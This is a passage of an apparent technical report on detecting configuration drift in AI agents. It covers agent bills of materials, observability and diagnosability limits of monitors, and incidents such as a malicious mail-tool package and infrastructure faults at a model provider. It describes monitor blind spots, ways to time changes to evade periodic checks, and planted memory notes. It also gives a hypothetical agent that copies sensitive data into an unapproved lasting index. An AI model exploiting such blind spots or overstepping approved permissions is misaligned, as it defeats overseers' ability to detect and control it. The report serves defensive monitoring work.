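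*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a format for recording these permissions. The format covers the agent's owner and purpose, its model, hashes of its prompts, and the source, permissions and side effects of each tool. It also has fields for memory, the scope of credentials, which actions need approval, communication with other agents, and which logs exist. A company can mark a field as unknown and can supply a hash in place of a confidential prompt.

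Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents and then introduced up to three random changes into each record, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or switching off a log. Their comparison program found all 33 changes and classified each correctly. Because the program compared the fields of each edited record with those of the original, the test shows only that a company can catch risky changes that someone writes down. The program would miss a credential that an administrator widened without editing the file, and Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

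The format also scored 14 out of 16 for coverage, compared with 1 to 2 for the older bills of materials. But its designers chose the 16 topics, most of which the older formats were never meant to cover. The designers' scores for how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident are perhaps more useful. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 and agents built around document search averaged 21.0, because many lacked adequate logs, hashes of tool descriptions or records of prompt changes.

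Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* comes with a reference schema for an Agent Bill of Materials, a validator and 12 unit tests. A schema validator checks whether a document has the required form, so a document can pass even if it doesn't match the agent it is supposed to describe.

The Agent Skill Bill of Materials lists the packaged skills that an agent installs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a program that generates such a bill in CycloneDX, an existing standard format. SkillFortify also analyses each skill before installation to check whether it could use resources beyond those it declares. It grades access to a resource as none, read, write or admin. A companion lockfile records the versions chosen, a trust score and the status of the analysis.

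Bhardwaj proves that, within the paper's model, a skill that passes SkillFortify's check can't exceed its declared capabilities. On a benchmark of 540 skills, half of them malicious, SkillFortify raised no false alarms, and its reported scores imply that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones. The more elaborate part of the method, which traces how information flows through a skill, found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. SkillFortify checks a skill's files before they run, so it can't show what an agent has loaded six months later.

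### Tests of Agentic Configuration Management

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* builds its record from the agent's software instead of a form that someone fills in. It has adapters for LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three popular toolkits for building agents. Each adapter reads an application's configuration and translates it into a common graph of components and dependencies. This graph is closer to the running agent than a handwritten manifest, but the adapter still declares some of it. CrewAI, for instance, settles part of the order of work only at run time, so the adapter has to fill it in. Even with LangGraph, which exposes its whole workflow, four of the recorded properties came from the adapter rather than the application.

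The paper ran 27 scenarios on all three toolkits, including new revisions, releases and agents created at run time. Every scenario ended as expected. Because the expected results came from the model's own rules, this shows that the program follows those rules, but not that the rules suit a real company.

A second set of tests examined which other components need review after a change. If somebody edits a prompt, ACM marks the agent that uses it, then the workflow that uses the agent, and continues until a pass marks nothing new. In a configuration of 11 components, small and medium changes affected two components and a change of model affected five. The results were identical for all three toolkits, as expected, because the same algorithm ran on equivalent graphs. In a separate configuration of 13 components, checking only direct dependencies found six of the nine affected components, while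 ACM found all nine. That configuration was built to contain an indirect dependency, so the test doesn't measure how often real agents have them.

ACM also keeps a separate graph of what happened at run time. It rebuilds this graph by replaying reported events and links each running item to the exact revision it came from. Events never alter the approved record. If they did, an unapproved change could gradually become part of the baseline used to detect such changes. But the runtime graph can include only what the toolkit reports.

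Of the records described so far, only two include evidence from a running agent.

| Record | Main contents | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KYA hash (Quadri) | Selected fields of the agent's definition | Declaration |
| KYA oversight log (Quadri) | Configured and actual human oversight | Running agent |
| AgentRiskBOM (Dutta and Moharir) | Tools, permissions, memory, approvals, logs | Declaration |
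| Agent Skill Bill of Materials (Bhardwaj) | Installed skills | Analysis of skills before they run |
| ACM baseline (*Agentic Configuration Management*) | Exact revisions and their dependencies | Toolkit configuration, partly declared |
| ACM runtime graph (*Agentic Configuration Management*) | Items created and changed during a run | Events from the running agent |

### Approved changes that add up to a breach

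Reviewers can use ACM to see which components a change affects, but ACM doesn't compute whether the resulting combination breaks a policy. Campbell illustrates this problem with two invented sequences of changes. Both start with an agent that reads one dataset and writes summaries to an internal reporting system. A policy forbids the agent from sending data outside.

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence |
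|---|---|---|
| 1 | May create temporary internal stores for the first dataset, with a time limit | Gains a second tool for writing summaries |
| 2 | May read a second, sensitive dataset | May write to the reporting system more often |
| 3 | May delegate to a child agent, which inherits the permissions to read and to create stores | Gains a tool for formatting summaries |

Reviewers approve every change. What they understand each change cᵢ to allow is within the policy limits at the time, written grant(cᵢ) ⊆ P(tᵢ), but they don't compute what the accumulated components can do together.

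According to Campbell, after step 3 of the first sequence the agent can, without approval, copy the second dataset into a store meant for the first, keep the store past its time limit as a searchable index, and give the child agent a standing credential to search it. The company would then have a lasting copy of sensitive data that appears in no inventory and breaks the policy limits on purpose, duration and delegation. The agent could do this without being malicious, since keeping an index is a sensible way to avoid reading the same data twice.

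The second sequence also adds three things, which let the agent write its summaries in different words, more often and in another format. The policy allows all of this, and combining them gives the agent no new abilities.

After step 3 in both sequences, the running components are exactly the approved ones, so E = B and D is empty. Comparing components therefore cannot distinguish the dangerous agent from the harmless one. (The paper says at one point that the component difference is "equally non-empty" in both sequences. That is true of the difference between the current and original baselines, but not of D as the paper defines it.) D becomes non-empty only when the agent builds the index, which adds an unapproved store to E. Checking what the components can reach together could flag the danger before the copy exists.

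### When does the first sequence cross the line?

Campbell places the breach at step 3, but two of the three violations don't involve the child agent. After step 2, the agent can already read the second dataset and create stores. Whether it can put that dataset into a store depends on the conditions attached to step 1, which are that the stores are only for the first dataset and that they expire.

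| What enforces the conditions on the stores | When the forbidden copy first becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing; they exist only in the approval document | Step 2 |
| Guardrails that bind both the agent and its child | Never |
| Guardrails that bind the agent but not its child | Step 3 |

If nothing enforces the conditions, the agent could break the time limit after step 1 by keeping a copy of the first dataset. This would require no combination of approvals, because the fault would be in a single approval that allowed more than the reviewers understood. If guardrails enforce the conditions on both agents, delegation adds no way around them.

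Step 3 is the right crossing point if the guardrails apply to the agent's own identity and the child runs under another. It is also right if the policy forbids only copies that are misplaced, permanent and delegated all at once, but the paper treats these as separate violations. On the most natural reading, the crossing comes at step 2, which the paper marks as benign. A company that relied on that label would leave the agent able to copy a sensitive dataset until someone proposed a child agent.

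The general point still holds after this correction. Permission to create stores and permission to read the second dataset can each be acceptable alone but unacceptable together, and two steps are enough to show this.

Policies also appear twice in the model. The starting configuration B lists the ban on sending data outside as a component, but the guardrails G also consist of deny rules, network limits and quotas. At one point the paper includes these restrictions in the policy limits P as well. This overlap affects the second sequence. Relaxing the rate limit there weakens a guardrail, so exercisable capability may grow while potential reach stays the same, but the paper adds the relaxed limit to B as if it were a new component.

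The cleanest fix is to record each rule in B as one that should be in force, and to include it in G only while it is in force. The suspended mail rule then stays in B but drops out of E and G, so it shows up as a difference in the component comparison, and the estimate of exercisable capability rises.

Campbell, an independent researcher working alone, has not tested the model but outlines an experiment in which a simulator would apply sequences of approved changes and measure how many planted breaches the method finds. Campbell predicts that the method will catch breaches missed by existing tools, which examine permissions at a single moment. That advantage may be smaller than expected, because the alarm condition depends only on the current B, G and P. An existing tool with the same policy limits and the same model of reach would raise the same alarm. The approval history adds an explanation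 of how the breach came about, including which change completed it.

### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose the operator of the invoice agent's mail tool rewrites the tool's code but keeps its name, description and input format. This is component drift, by definition, because the component has changed. But a monitor compares identifiers, such as names, version numbers and hashes, so it can miss the change if the old and new components share an identifier.

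A better identifier sometimes solves the problem. The malicious postmark-mcp update had a new version number, so a manifest that specified the exact package version would have exposed it. A hash of the tool's description, which AgentRiskBOM records, would have exposed it only if the description had also changed. Customers can't hash the code on a remote server, so if they see only the tool list, new code there is runtime-only drift.

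The definition also doesn't specify how finely to divide an agent into components. The ledger gains entries every day, and treating each one as drift would be silly. Approving the ledger as a single data source avoids this, because new entries are then part of the normal use of an approved component.

The same approach works less well for memory. If B lists the invoice agent's memory store as one component, no note the agent writes counts as drift. Yet a note such as "always accept new bank details from this supplier" works like a line in the system prompt, where an unapproved addition would count. If B fixes the store's exact contents, every useful note counts as drift, and people will soon stop reading the alerts. An attacker can use a document to plant a note like the one about bank details, and Chu's *Systematic Survey* warns that there may be nothing unusual to detect either when the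 note is planted or when it takes effect.

A workable compromise is to keep two stores. One holds standing guidance that the agent can read but not change, and its contents are part of the approved configuration. The other holds the agent's own notes, and the approved configuration records only that this store exists and who may write to it. Reviewers then have a short text to approve, and any edit to that text is visible. The model can still obey an instruction in the notes, since it receives the contents of both stores as text. For estimating what the agent can do, the cautious assumption is that the notes might contain anything that someone able to influence them could write.

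A manifest can also be wrong from the start. Suppose the invoice agent went live with a fifth tool that nobody had listed. B is the recorded set, so the tool is in E \ B from the first day. Checking the running agent would reveal the tool, but comparing today's manifest with last month's would not, because both omit it.

The outcome is worse if the company created the manifest by scanning the agent after someone had installed the tool. The scan would list the tool, and a manager would sign the result. E would then equal B, D would be empty, and the signature would be valid, although no one had meant to approve the tool. Campbell accepts that a signed manifest can't show that the approved configuration was appropriate. Hardware-backed proof that the agent is running exactly what the manifest lists wouldn't help either, since the manifest lists the tool. Someone has to compare the manifest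 with the agent's purpose and ask why a program that processes invoices needs a fifth tool.

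## Why drift detection depends on what can be observed

Drift detection compares an agent's manifest with the running agent. Even if the manifest is correct, a monitor can observe the agent only through the records it receives, such as tool lists, replies, logs and version numbers. If a change affects none of those records, no analysis of them can reveal it.

### The argument

The argument has two premises.

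1. A detector's verdict depends only on its observations and its built-in assumptions. If O(h) is everything that reaches the detector from a history h, its verdict is f(O(h)) for some fixed rule f.
2. For some kinds of drift, there is a history with drift, h₁, and a history without it, h₀, such that O(h₁) = O(h₀).

The detector therefore gives the same output in both cases: f(O(h₁)) = f(O(h₀)). If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in h₀, and if it doesn't, it misses the drift in h₁.

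The invoice agent's mail tool runs on an outside company's server. In h₁, the server's operator installs code that sends a blind copy of every message to a stranger, and in h₀ the operator installs nothing. If the tool's name, description and replies stay the same, and the monitor reads only those, it receives identical data in both histories. A better rule, or a better language model applying it, changes f but not O, so the monitor still can't tell the two histories apart.

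Premise 1 is close to a definition, so the dispute is over whether premise 2 holds in a given case. A company can make premise 2 false by adding an observation that differs between the two histories. It can also assume that one of the histories didn't happen, for example by trusting that the operator never changes the code without changing the version number. The verdict may then be correct, but the monitor can't test that assumption from its records.

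A detector can also give an inconclusive result. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes monitors that return "true", "false" or a question mark, which means that the observations so far are compatible with both answers. This avoids the error, but someone still has to decide how to respond to a question mark.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how detection depends on what can be observed, in the case of AI agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. Both an agent and an ordinary package installer hold a connection to a remote service and run commands. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that isn't AI. Their test used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every twin. Their own detector, which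 also identified the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the runs. The test was small and used one workstation, but the improvement came from an extra observation, which is consistent with their argument.

### Ways around the argument

Many hidden changes eventually have visible effects, but a monitor can't always rely on this. Bollig describes four small systems in which the monitor observes ordinary records and warnings but never the hidden event.

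| What the monitor receives from the hidden event onwards | Can it tell that the event happened? |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary records, then only warnings | Yes, within two steps |
| Only ordinary records | Never |
| A blank, then only ordinary records | Yes, at once, if it knows that a record was due |
| Ordinary records for any length of time, then only warnings | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

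A mail tool that sends blind copies but otherwise works perfectly can produce ordinary records indefinitely. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in tests of its method, which records a tool's replies to a bank of test inputs at approval and later repeats a random selection of those inputs. For two replaced tools, no input in the bank triggered the behaviour that had changed. The check therefore accepted both replacements every time, however many inputs it used, although both corrupted results in the agent's actual work.

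Waiting for effects can also be costly. If an administrator widens the accounting credential, the first visible effect could be a payment.

A vendor's announcement of a change is itself an observation, so it helps whenever it arrives. But an attacker won't send one, and ordinary version numbers are an imperfect substitute. Chen and colleagues retested 59 tools from 16 published tool servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different replies from those on record even though their pinned versions hadn't changed. Some may have been returning new data rather than running new code, but the version number didn't show either kind of change.

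The same limit applies to a randomised detector. Suppose it raises an alarm with probability a when it receives a given set of observations. If h₀ and h₁ both produce those observations, it detects the drift with probability a and raises a false alarm with probability a. Setting a to one half catches half the changes but also raises a false alarm in half the unchanged cases, the same as flipping a coin. If drift alters the observations in only 5% of cases, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most five percentage points.

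Choosing at random what to check can improve detection because it changes what is observed. With 32 random inputs, ProbeID's exact comparison wrongly accepted a replacement in 0.6% of trials on the eight tools whose differences the input bank could reveal. With 64 or more inputs, it accepted none. Random selection didn't help with the two tools whose differences the bank couldn't reveal.

### Observability and diagnosability

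In control theory, a system is observable if one can recover its complete state from its outputs. It is diagnosable for an event if one can tell from the outputs, within a bounded delay, that the event has happened.

Being able to detect changes to an agent's configuration doesn't guarantee knowing what the configuration is, or the reverse. The company could learn from a version number that the mail tool had changed without learning anything about the new code. If an administrator suspends the mail rule at two o'clock and restores it at three, knowing the full configuration at four won't reveal the suspension unless that configuration includes a record of past changes.

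Sampath and colleagues gave the standard definition of diagnosability in 1995. Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, trace it to work on car engines and heating systems, where engineers had few sensors and wanted to know, for instance, whether a valve had stuck. For a single hidden event f, the definition is:

(∃n)(∀s ∈ L with f in s)(∀t ∈ L/s): |t| ≥ n ⇒ every ω ∈ L with P(ω) = P(st) contains f

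Here L is the set of possible histories, s is a history in which f has happened, and t is a continuation of s. The function P deletes the events that the monitor can't observe, so ω is any history that looks the same to the monitor as s followed by t. The definition requires a single number n for the whole system such that, once n more events have followed f, every history compatible with the observations contains f.

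Let f be the event in which the mail tool's operator permanently replaces its code. Suppose the tool list shows a version number that changes whenever the code does, and the application receives a fresh list at least once in every 50 events. Within 50 events after the replacement, the application then receives a list with the new number, which cannot appear in any history without the replacement. So f is diagnosable with n = 50.

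If the list shows no version number and the new code replies exactly as the old code would, then for every n some history without the code change looks the same, so f is not diagnosable with any detector.

The bound is measured in events, and 50 events could take a minute on a busy Monday or a whole weekend. The example also assumes that the replacement is permanent. If the operator restores the old code before the next list arrives, the monitor never receives the evidence. Lafortune and colleagues note that a monitor would ideally detect each occurrence of an intermittent fault before it is repaired. They also point out that delayed observations do less damage than lost ones. A late notice of a change delays detection, but a lost notice may have been the only evidence.

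Bollig's basic definition doesn't require a common bound n, so the last system in the table is diagnosable under it but not under Sampath and colleagues' definition. For an agent that drafts payments, the stricter definition is the useful one.

A company can detect a change without knowing when it happened. *Observability and diagnosability of finite state systems* (2016) distinguishes the delay before an event is detected from uncertainty about when it occurred. If the company knows only that the mail tool changed sometime last week, it has to review every message from that week.

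Given a finite model of a system, a program can check diagnosability in polynomial time. It runs two copies of the model side by side and searches for two histories, one with the event and one without, that look the same to the monitor indefinitely. The result is reliable only if the model is accurate. For example, if the model omits the possibility that an operator changes code without changing the version number, the program will wrongly report that the monitor can detect every replacement.

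"Observability" has another meaning in supervisory control, the branch of the theory in which a supervisor blocks certain events. Lafortune and colleagues explain that a specification is observable in this sense if histories that look the same to the supervisor never require different control actions. This suggests a practical way to handle hidden changes. If the company never lets ledger data reach the mail tool, it protects the ledger without needing to know whether the operator has changed the tool.

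### Campbell's guarantees

Campbell states two properties for a detector that raises an alarm when effective_reach(B; G) contains something outside the policy limits P. "Relative soundness" means every alarm is genuine, provided that P is correct, the inventory of visible components is accurate, and the calculation doesn't overestimate reach. "Observability-bounded completeness" means the detector also catches every violation in which the forbidden capability is observable.

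These properties follow almost by definition. Campbell argues that "the trigger predicate is the violation predicate", meaning that the condition that sets off the alarm is the same one that defines a violation. Any program that correctly evaluates a definition on correct inputs has this kind of guarantee. The properties show that any errors must enter through the inputs, but not how often errors will occur.

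The completeness claim also needs two corrections. First, the stated assumptions rule out overestimates of reach but not underestimates, and an underestimate can hide a violation, which Campbell lists as a cause of missed drift a few lines later. Second, the alarm uses B, so a hidden component in the running configuration E can't affect it. Hidden components matter when the monitor compares E with B, or if it calculates the alarm from E.

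The table applies Campbell's causes of error to the invoice agent. It also includes two causes, late records and tampering, from *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026), which describes a monitor that checks agents' activity against expectations.

| Cause | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy limits are too strict or out of date | False alarm | The policy still forbids mail to an auditor whom managers have since allowed |
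| The inventory lists something that isn't there | False alarm | A scan reports a tool that someone removed last week |
| The analysis overestimates reach | False alarm | It assumes that the mail tool can attach files |
| A record arrives late | False alarm | The monitor sees an upgrade before it sees the approval |
| A component or change is hidden | Missed drift | The operator replaces the mail tool's code |
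| The analysis underestimates reach | Missed drift | It overlooks ledger entries in payment confirmations |
| The analysis credits a guardrail that isn't working | Missed drift | It counts the suspended mail rule as active |
| The policy omits a limit | Missed drift | Nobody wrote down that drafts need a second reviewer |
| Someone tampers with the monitor | Missed drift | An attacker supplies a plausible but false tool list |

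### How much a monitor would catch

Suppose a monitor can observe changes in seven of the invoice agent's ten components. If exactly one component changes, and each is equally likely to change, the monitor has at most a 70% chance of detecting it. The chance may be lower, because the monitor can receive evidence of a change and still fail to detect it.

The equal-likelihood assumption is generous. If each of the three hidden components changes three times as often as each visible one, the upper limit is:

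7 × 1 / (7 × 1 + 3 × 3) = 7/16 ≈ 44%

Dangerous combinations of components can be even harder to detect. Sending ledger data outside the company took four components working together. Suppose all four are unapproved additions, and the detector must see all of them to identify the danger. If it can see only seven of the ten components, chosen at random, it has a one in six chance of seeing all four.

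Campbell outlined a simulation but didn't run it. One prediction for it is that coverage will decline gradually as the observable share of E falls. No later study appears to have tested this prediction. The calculation for four components gives some reason to doubt it, at least for breaches that depend on several hidden parts.

The closest measurement comes from *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), which studies self-improving agents whose environment changes. In Seaquest, an Atari game, monitoring missed a smaller share of failures as the researchers added randomly chosen checks.

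| Random checks added | Failures missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 16 | 14% |
| 32 | 4% |

With every available check added, the share of failures missed was 2% in Seaquest but 15% in Kangaroo, another game, where the false-alarm rate also rose from 1% to 4%. These results support the idea that more observation catches more failures. They don't show how detection in deployed agents varies with the share of components observed, because the study counted checks rather than measuring that share, and it looked at changes in the environment rather than in an agent's configuration.

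Timing reduces the figures further. Suppose an administrator suspends the mail rule for ten minutes within an hour, and the monitor checks the rule once at a random moment in that hour. The chance of detecting the suspension is 10/60, or one in six. If this happens on seven days, with independent check times, the chance of detecting at least one suspension is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72%. An attacker who knows the monitor always checks on the hour can start each suspension at five past and avoid detection every time.

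Canale and Soulis's detector is designed to run hourly, so it can miss agents that are active only between scans. In one experiment, about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently. For some providers, the detector could identify a connection only while Windows kept the provider's domain name in its cache, which was for one to five minutes. If an agent looked up the name once and left no other evidence, an hourly scan at a random moment would have between a 1 in 60 and a 1 in 12 chance of identifying the connection. Each scan took only about 154 milliseconds, so scanning every minute would use around nine seconds of computing time per hour.

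Coverage also determines how much reassurance a silent monitor provides. Suppose that the chance of drift is 10% before anyone looks, and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. With coverage c, the probability of drift after silence is:

0.1(1 − c) / (0.1(1 − c) + 0.9)

| Coverage | Probability of drift after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 70% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

At 20% coverage, a scan that finds no drift hardly changes the estimate. Repeating the scan doesn't necessarily help either. If the same three components are always hidden, a second scan that finds no drift leaves the probability at 3.2%, because it will miss whatever the first one missed.

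All these figures assume that the company knows there are ten components. If an unlisted eleventh exists, seven visible components give 64% coverage, but the monitor will still report 70%. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes declaring a minimum coverage before collecting data and counting the relevant items from independent inventories. If coverage falls below the minimum, or nobody knows the total, the verdict is "inconclusive". This rule seems right but inconvenient, since a monitor that follows it may return that verdict quite often.

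### When the observing tools are unreliable

The calculations so far assume that the records a monitor receives are accurate. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when they aren't, though it uses AI agents to check cloud infrastructure rather than the configurations of AI agents. For example, if a log is empty, either the server or the log-reading tool may have failed, and the checker can't tell which from the log alone.

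RIVA divides the work between two agents. The first chooses which property to verify and interprets the evidence, and the second devises and runs the checks. The first agent may reach a conclusion about a property only after K different checks. For example, RIVA might test whether a server is reachable by both pinging it and sending it a message.

The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which an agent must detect, locate or explain faults introduced into cloud applications. They ran each task five times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In some runs, the tool for reading logs or the one for reading performance metrics returned nothing and reported no error. The baseline was ReAct, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools.

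| System | Success with working tools | With a faulty log tool | With a faulty metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues say RIVA recovers accuracy from 27.3% to 50.0% when a tool is faulty, but most of that gain isn't recovery, because the faulty tools had barely lowered ReAct's average. On the harder task of locating a fault, a broken log tool halved both systems' scores, from 22.2% to 11.1% for ReAct and from 40.0% to 20.0% for RIVA.

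The researchers attribute most of RIVA's advantage when tools work correctly to the division of labour between its two agents. The K = 1 version divides the work the same way but does no better than ReAct, so the requirement for a second, different check probably matters more. The tasks also test faults that the benchmark introduces, rather than unapproved changes that accumulate slowly. Even the best result leaves nearly half the tasks unsolved.

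With K = 3, RIVA failed every task because the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to check the same property. The agents kept looking for a third until they ran out of steps. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that a future version continue with lower confidence instead.

A second check helps only if it can fail independently of the first. If two checks each silently give a wrong answer 10% of the time, both will be wrong 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they share a cause. Checks on the invoice agent's mail tool share a cause because the tool's list entry, version number and replies all come from the operator's server. An operator who wants to hide a change can falsify all three. The company would need evidence from another source, such as the mail provider's record of messages sent from the accounts mailbox.

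## Which parts can be seen, and by whom

The mail provider's record of sent messages is useful because the mail tool's operator doesn't control it. An operator, a customer and a mail provider can each inspect different things about the same tool, so visibility is a relation between a component and an observer at a given time. It can take four values:

- Direct: the observer can inspect the component itself, or the settings that determine what it does.
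- Partial: the observer can inspect some of it, such as a tool's description but not its code.
- Told: the observer depends on a statement from somebody else.
- None: the observer has no access, and nobody has to tell it anything.

The table shows these values for the invoice agent when the company runs its own harness and calls the model over the internet. The auditor works for the company and may read its systems, but has no agreement with anyone else.

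| Component | The company | Model provider | Mail tool's operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Told | Direct | None | Told |
| System prompt | Direct | Direct | None | Direct |
| Tool: read invoices | Direct | Partial | None | Direct |
| Tool: search the ledger | Direct | Partial | None | Direct |
| Tool: draft payments | Direct | Partial | None | Direct |
| Tool: send mail | Partial | Partial | Direct | Partial |
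| Memory store | Direct | Partial | None | Direct |
| Accounting credential | Direct | None | None | Direct |
| Mail credential | Direct | None | Direct | Direct |
| Mail rule | Direct | None | None | Direct |

The model provider receives the text that the harness assembles for the model, but not the tools' code, the credentials or the mail rule. The mail tool's operator receives each message and the credential for sending it.

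Each of the ten components is directly visible to at least one organisation, but no organisation can directly see all ten. The company can see eight, more than any other organisation, and hiring an auditor doesn't raise that number because the auditor starts with the company's own access. If the model provider also ran the harness, as in Anthropic's hosted service, the provider would hold the session log, and the company would depend on what the provider let it export.

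### Why a part stays hidden

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects experts' accounts of these obstacles for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts, plus staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop quotations by theme.

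Participants complained that they couldn't inspect what outside applications did with their data and didn't know which AI services employees were using on personal devices. One reviewed paper observes that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Rao and colleagues also list fragmented logging as a barrier. The parts of a distributed system keep separate logs that are hard to combine, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant.

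These are experts' opinions about what is difficult. The workshops and the review don't measure how many deployed systems have each problem. The passage on logging is based on workshop comments and three papers.

The obstacles are of four kinds, and each needs a different remedy.

| Kind of limit | Example for the invoice agent | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The harness keeps no record of its settings at the start of a run | Change the software |
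| Contractual | The mail tool's operator has a record of code changes but need not share it | Negotiate a right to it |
| Privacy | The memory store holds personal details about suppliers' staff | Remove or summarise the details |
| Cost | Nobody has time to read every new note | Check a sample, or automate the check |

Mistaking a legal barrier for a technical one, or the reverse, wastes money. A contractual right to logs is useless if no program writes them, and a better logging program won't help if the law forbids the provider to share the logs. Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that activity logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Workshop participants added that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost.

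An audit's success can depend on what the auditors can access. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Success relied heavily on having samples of the model's training data, and the team without them failed.

### The hosted model

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the infrastructure that served the models.

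| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Known extent | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting occasionally favoured words that didn't belong, such as Thai in an English answer | Three models, no percentage given | 2 September |
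| Word selection | Late August | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the likeliest next word | One model confirmed, others possible, no percentage given | 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault worsened on 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing (the way a service spreads requests over its servers) sent more short requests to the wrong machines. A conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to stay there, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% through Google's.

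Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, because the first complaints had looked like the usual variation in feedback. According to the status notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and releases them to a small group first. The evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach a good final answer. The results were also noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. The compiler bug could even appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

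Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the work by restricting when engineers could read customers' conversations, particularly those that no user had submitted as feedback. The table of observers lists the model provider as able to see the system prompt directly because the text arrives on its servers, but that doesn't mean every engineer there is allowed to open it.

The provider had access to all the relevant server settings and still needed weeks. Without signed evidence from the provider or tests of which model was answering, a customer had only the model's name, its answers and the status page. Suppose the invoice company had sent 100 test requests in mid-August, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. If the service routed each request independently, the chance that at least one would have been misrouted was 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Even then, the answer to a misrouted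 request might have looked normal.

Anthropic also says that users' reports helped it isolate the faults, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. In spring 2026, its evaluations still failed at first to reproduce the Claude Code problems, which had different causes.

### The outside mail tool

The malicious update to postmark-mcp added a single line of code that secretly copied users' emails to an outsider. Koi, the security company that discovered the update, says an impostor had copied the genuine tool from Postmark's public code repository and published the copy on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Agents that used the tool still received the normal message that the email had been sent.

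Users could also have found the change in the package's code or in their email logs. The package ran on their own machines, so they could compare its code with the previous version and find the extra line. Koi's automated scanner flagged the new version after the package's behaviour changed. The hidden recipient could show up in email logs, which Koi and Postmark both advised users to check. Customers of a remote tool server have only the email logs, because the server's code doesn't run on their machines.

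Accounts of the timing differ. Koi describes a pattern in which a tool behaves well for months before turning malicious. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, all 15 clean versions appeared within about two days, and a long list of versions is poor evidence of a long record of good behaviour. The public database of malicious packages listed the tool nine days after the malicious release. The developer deleted it from npm, but that did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

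Koi estimated that the tool was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. For this, it assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organisation. Koi, which sells a product for screening packages, calls the figures a guess.

Several 2026 studies measured how often tools change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the version history of every server in the official MCP registry, a public list of tool servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools that servers first offered with those in their latest versions.

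| Study | What changed | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Description, package or network address | 51.1% of servers with more than one version |
| Kraishan | Network address moved to a different host | 4.2% of servers with more than one version |
| Bharti | Anything in the registry entry | 11.9% of servers within 30 days |
| Bharti | Description | 3.3% of servers within 30 days |
| *MCPEvol-Bench* | Individual tools | 32.5% modified, 22.1% withdrawn |

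The figures in the first and third rows are closer than they look. Kraishan's 51.1% covers only the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, over as much as eleven months. That is equivalent to 21% of all 21,643 servers in the registry. Bharti found that most servers never changed during the study, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

Kraishan also reports that 40.6% of the servers with several versions changed "silently", a category that includes any rewritten description. Bharti notes that the registry limits descriptions to 100 characters, so many of these changes may be harmless edits to a blurb. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying, because the protocol does not notify applications that already use them. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the customer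 can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

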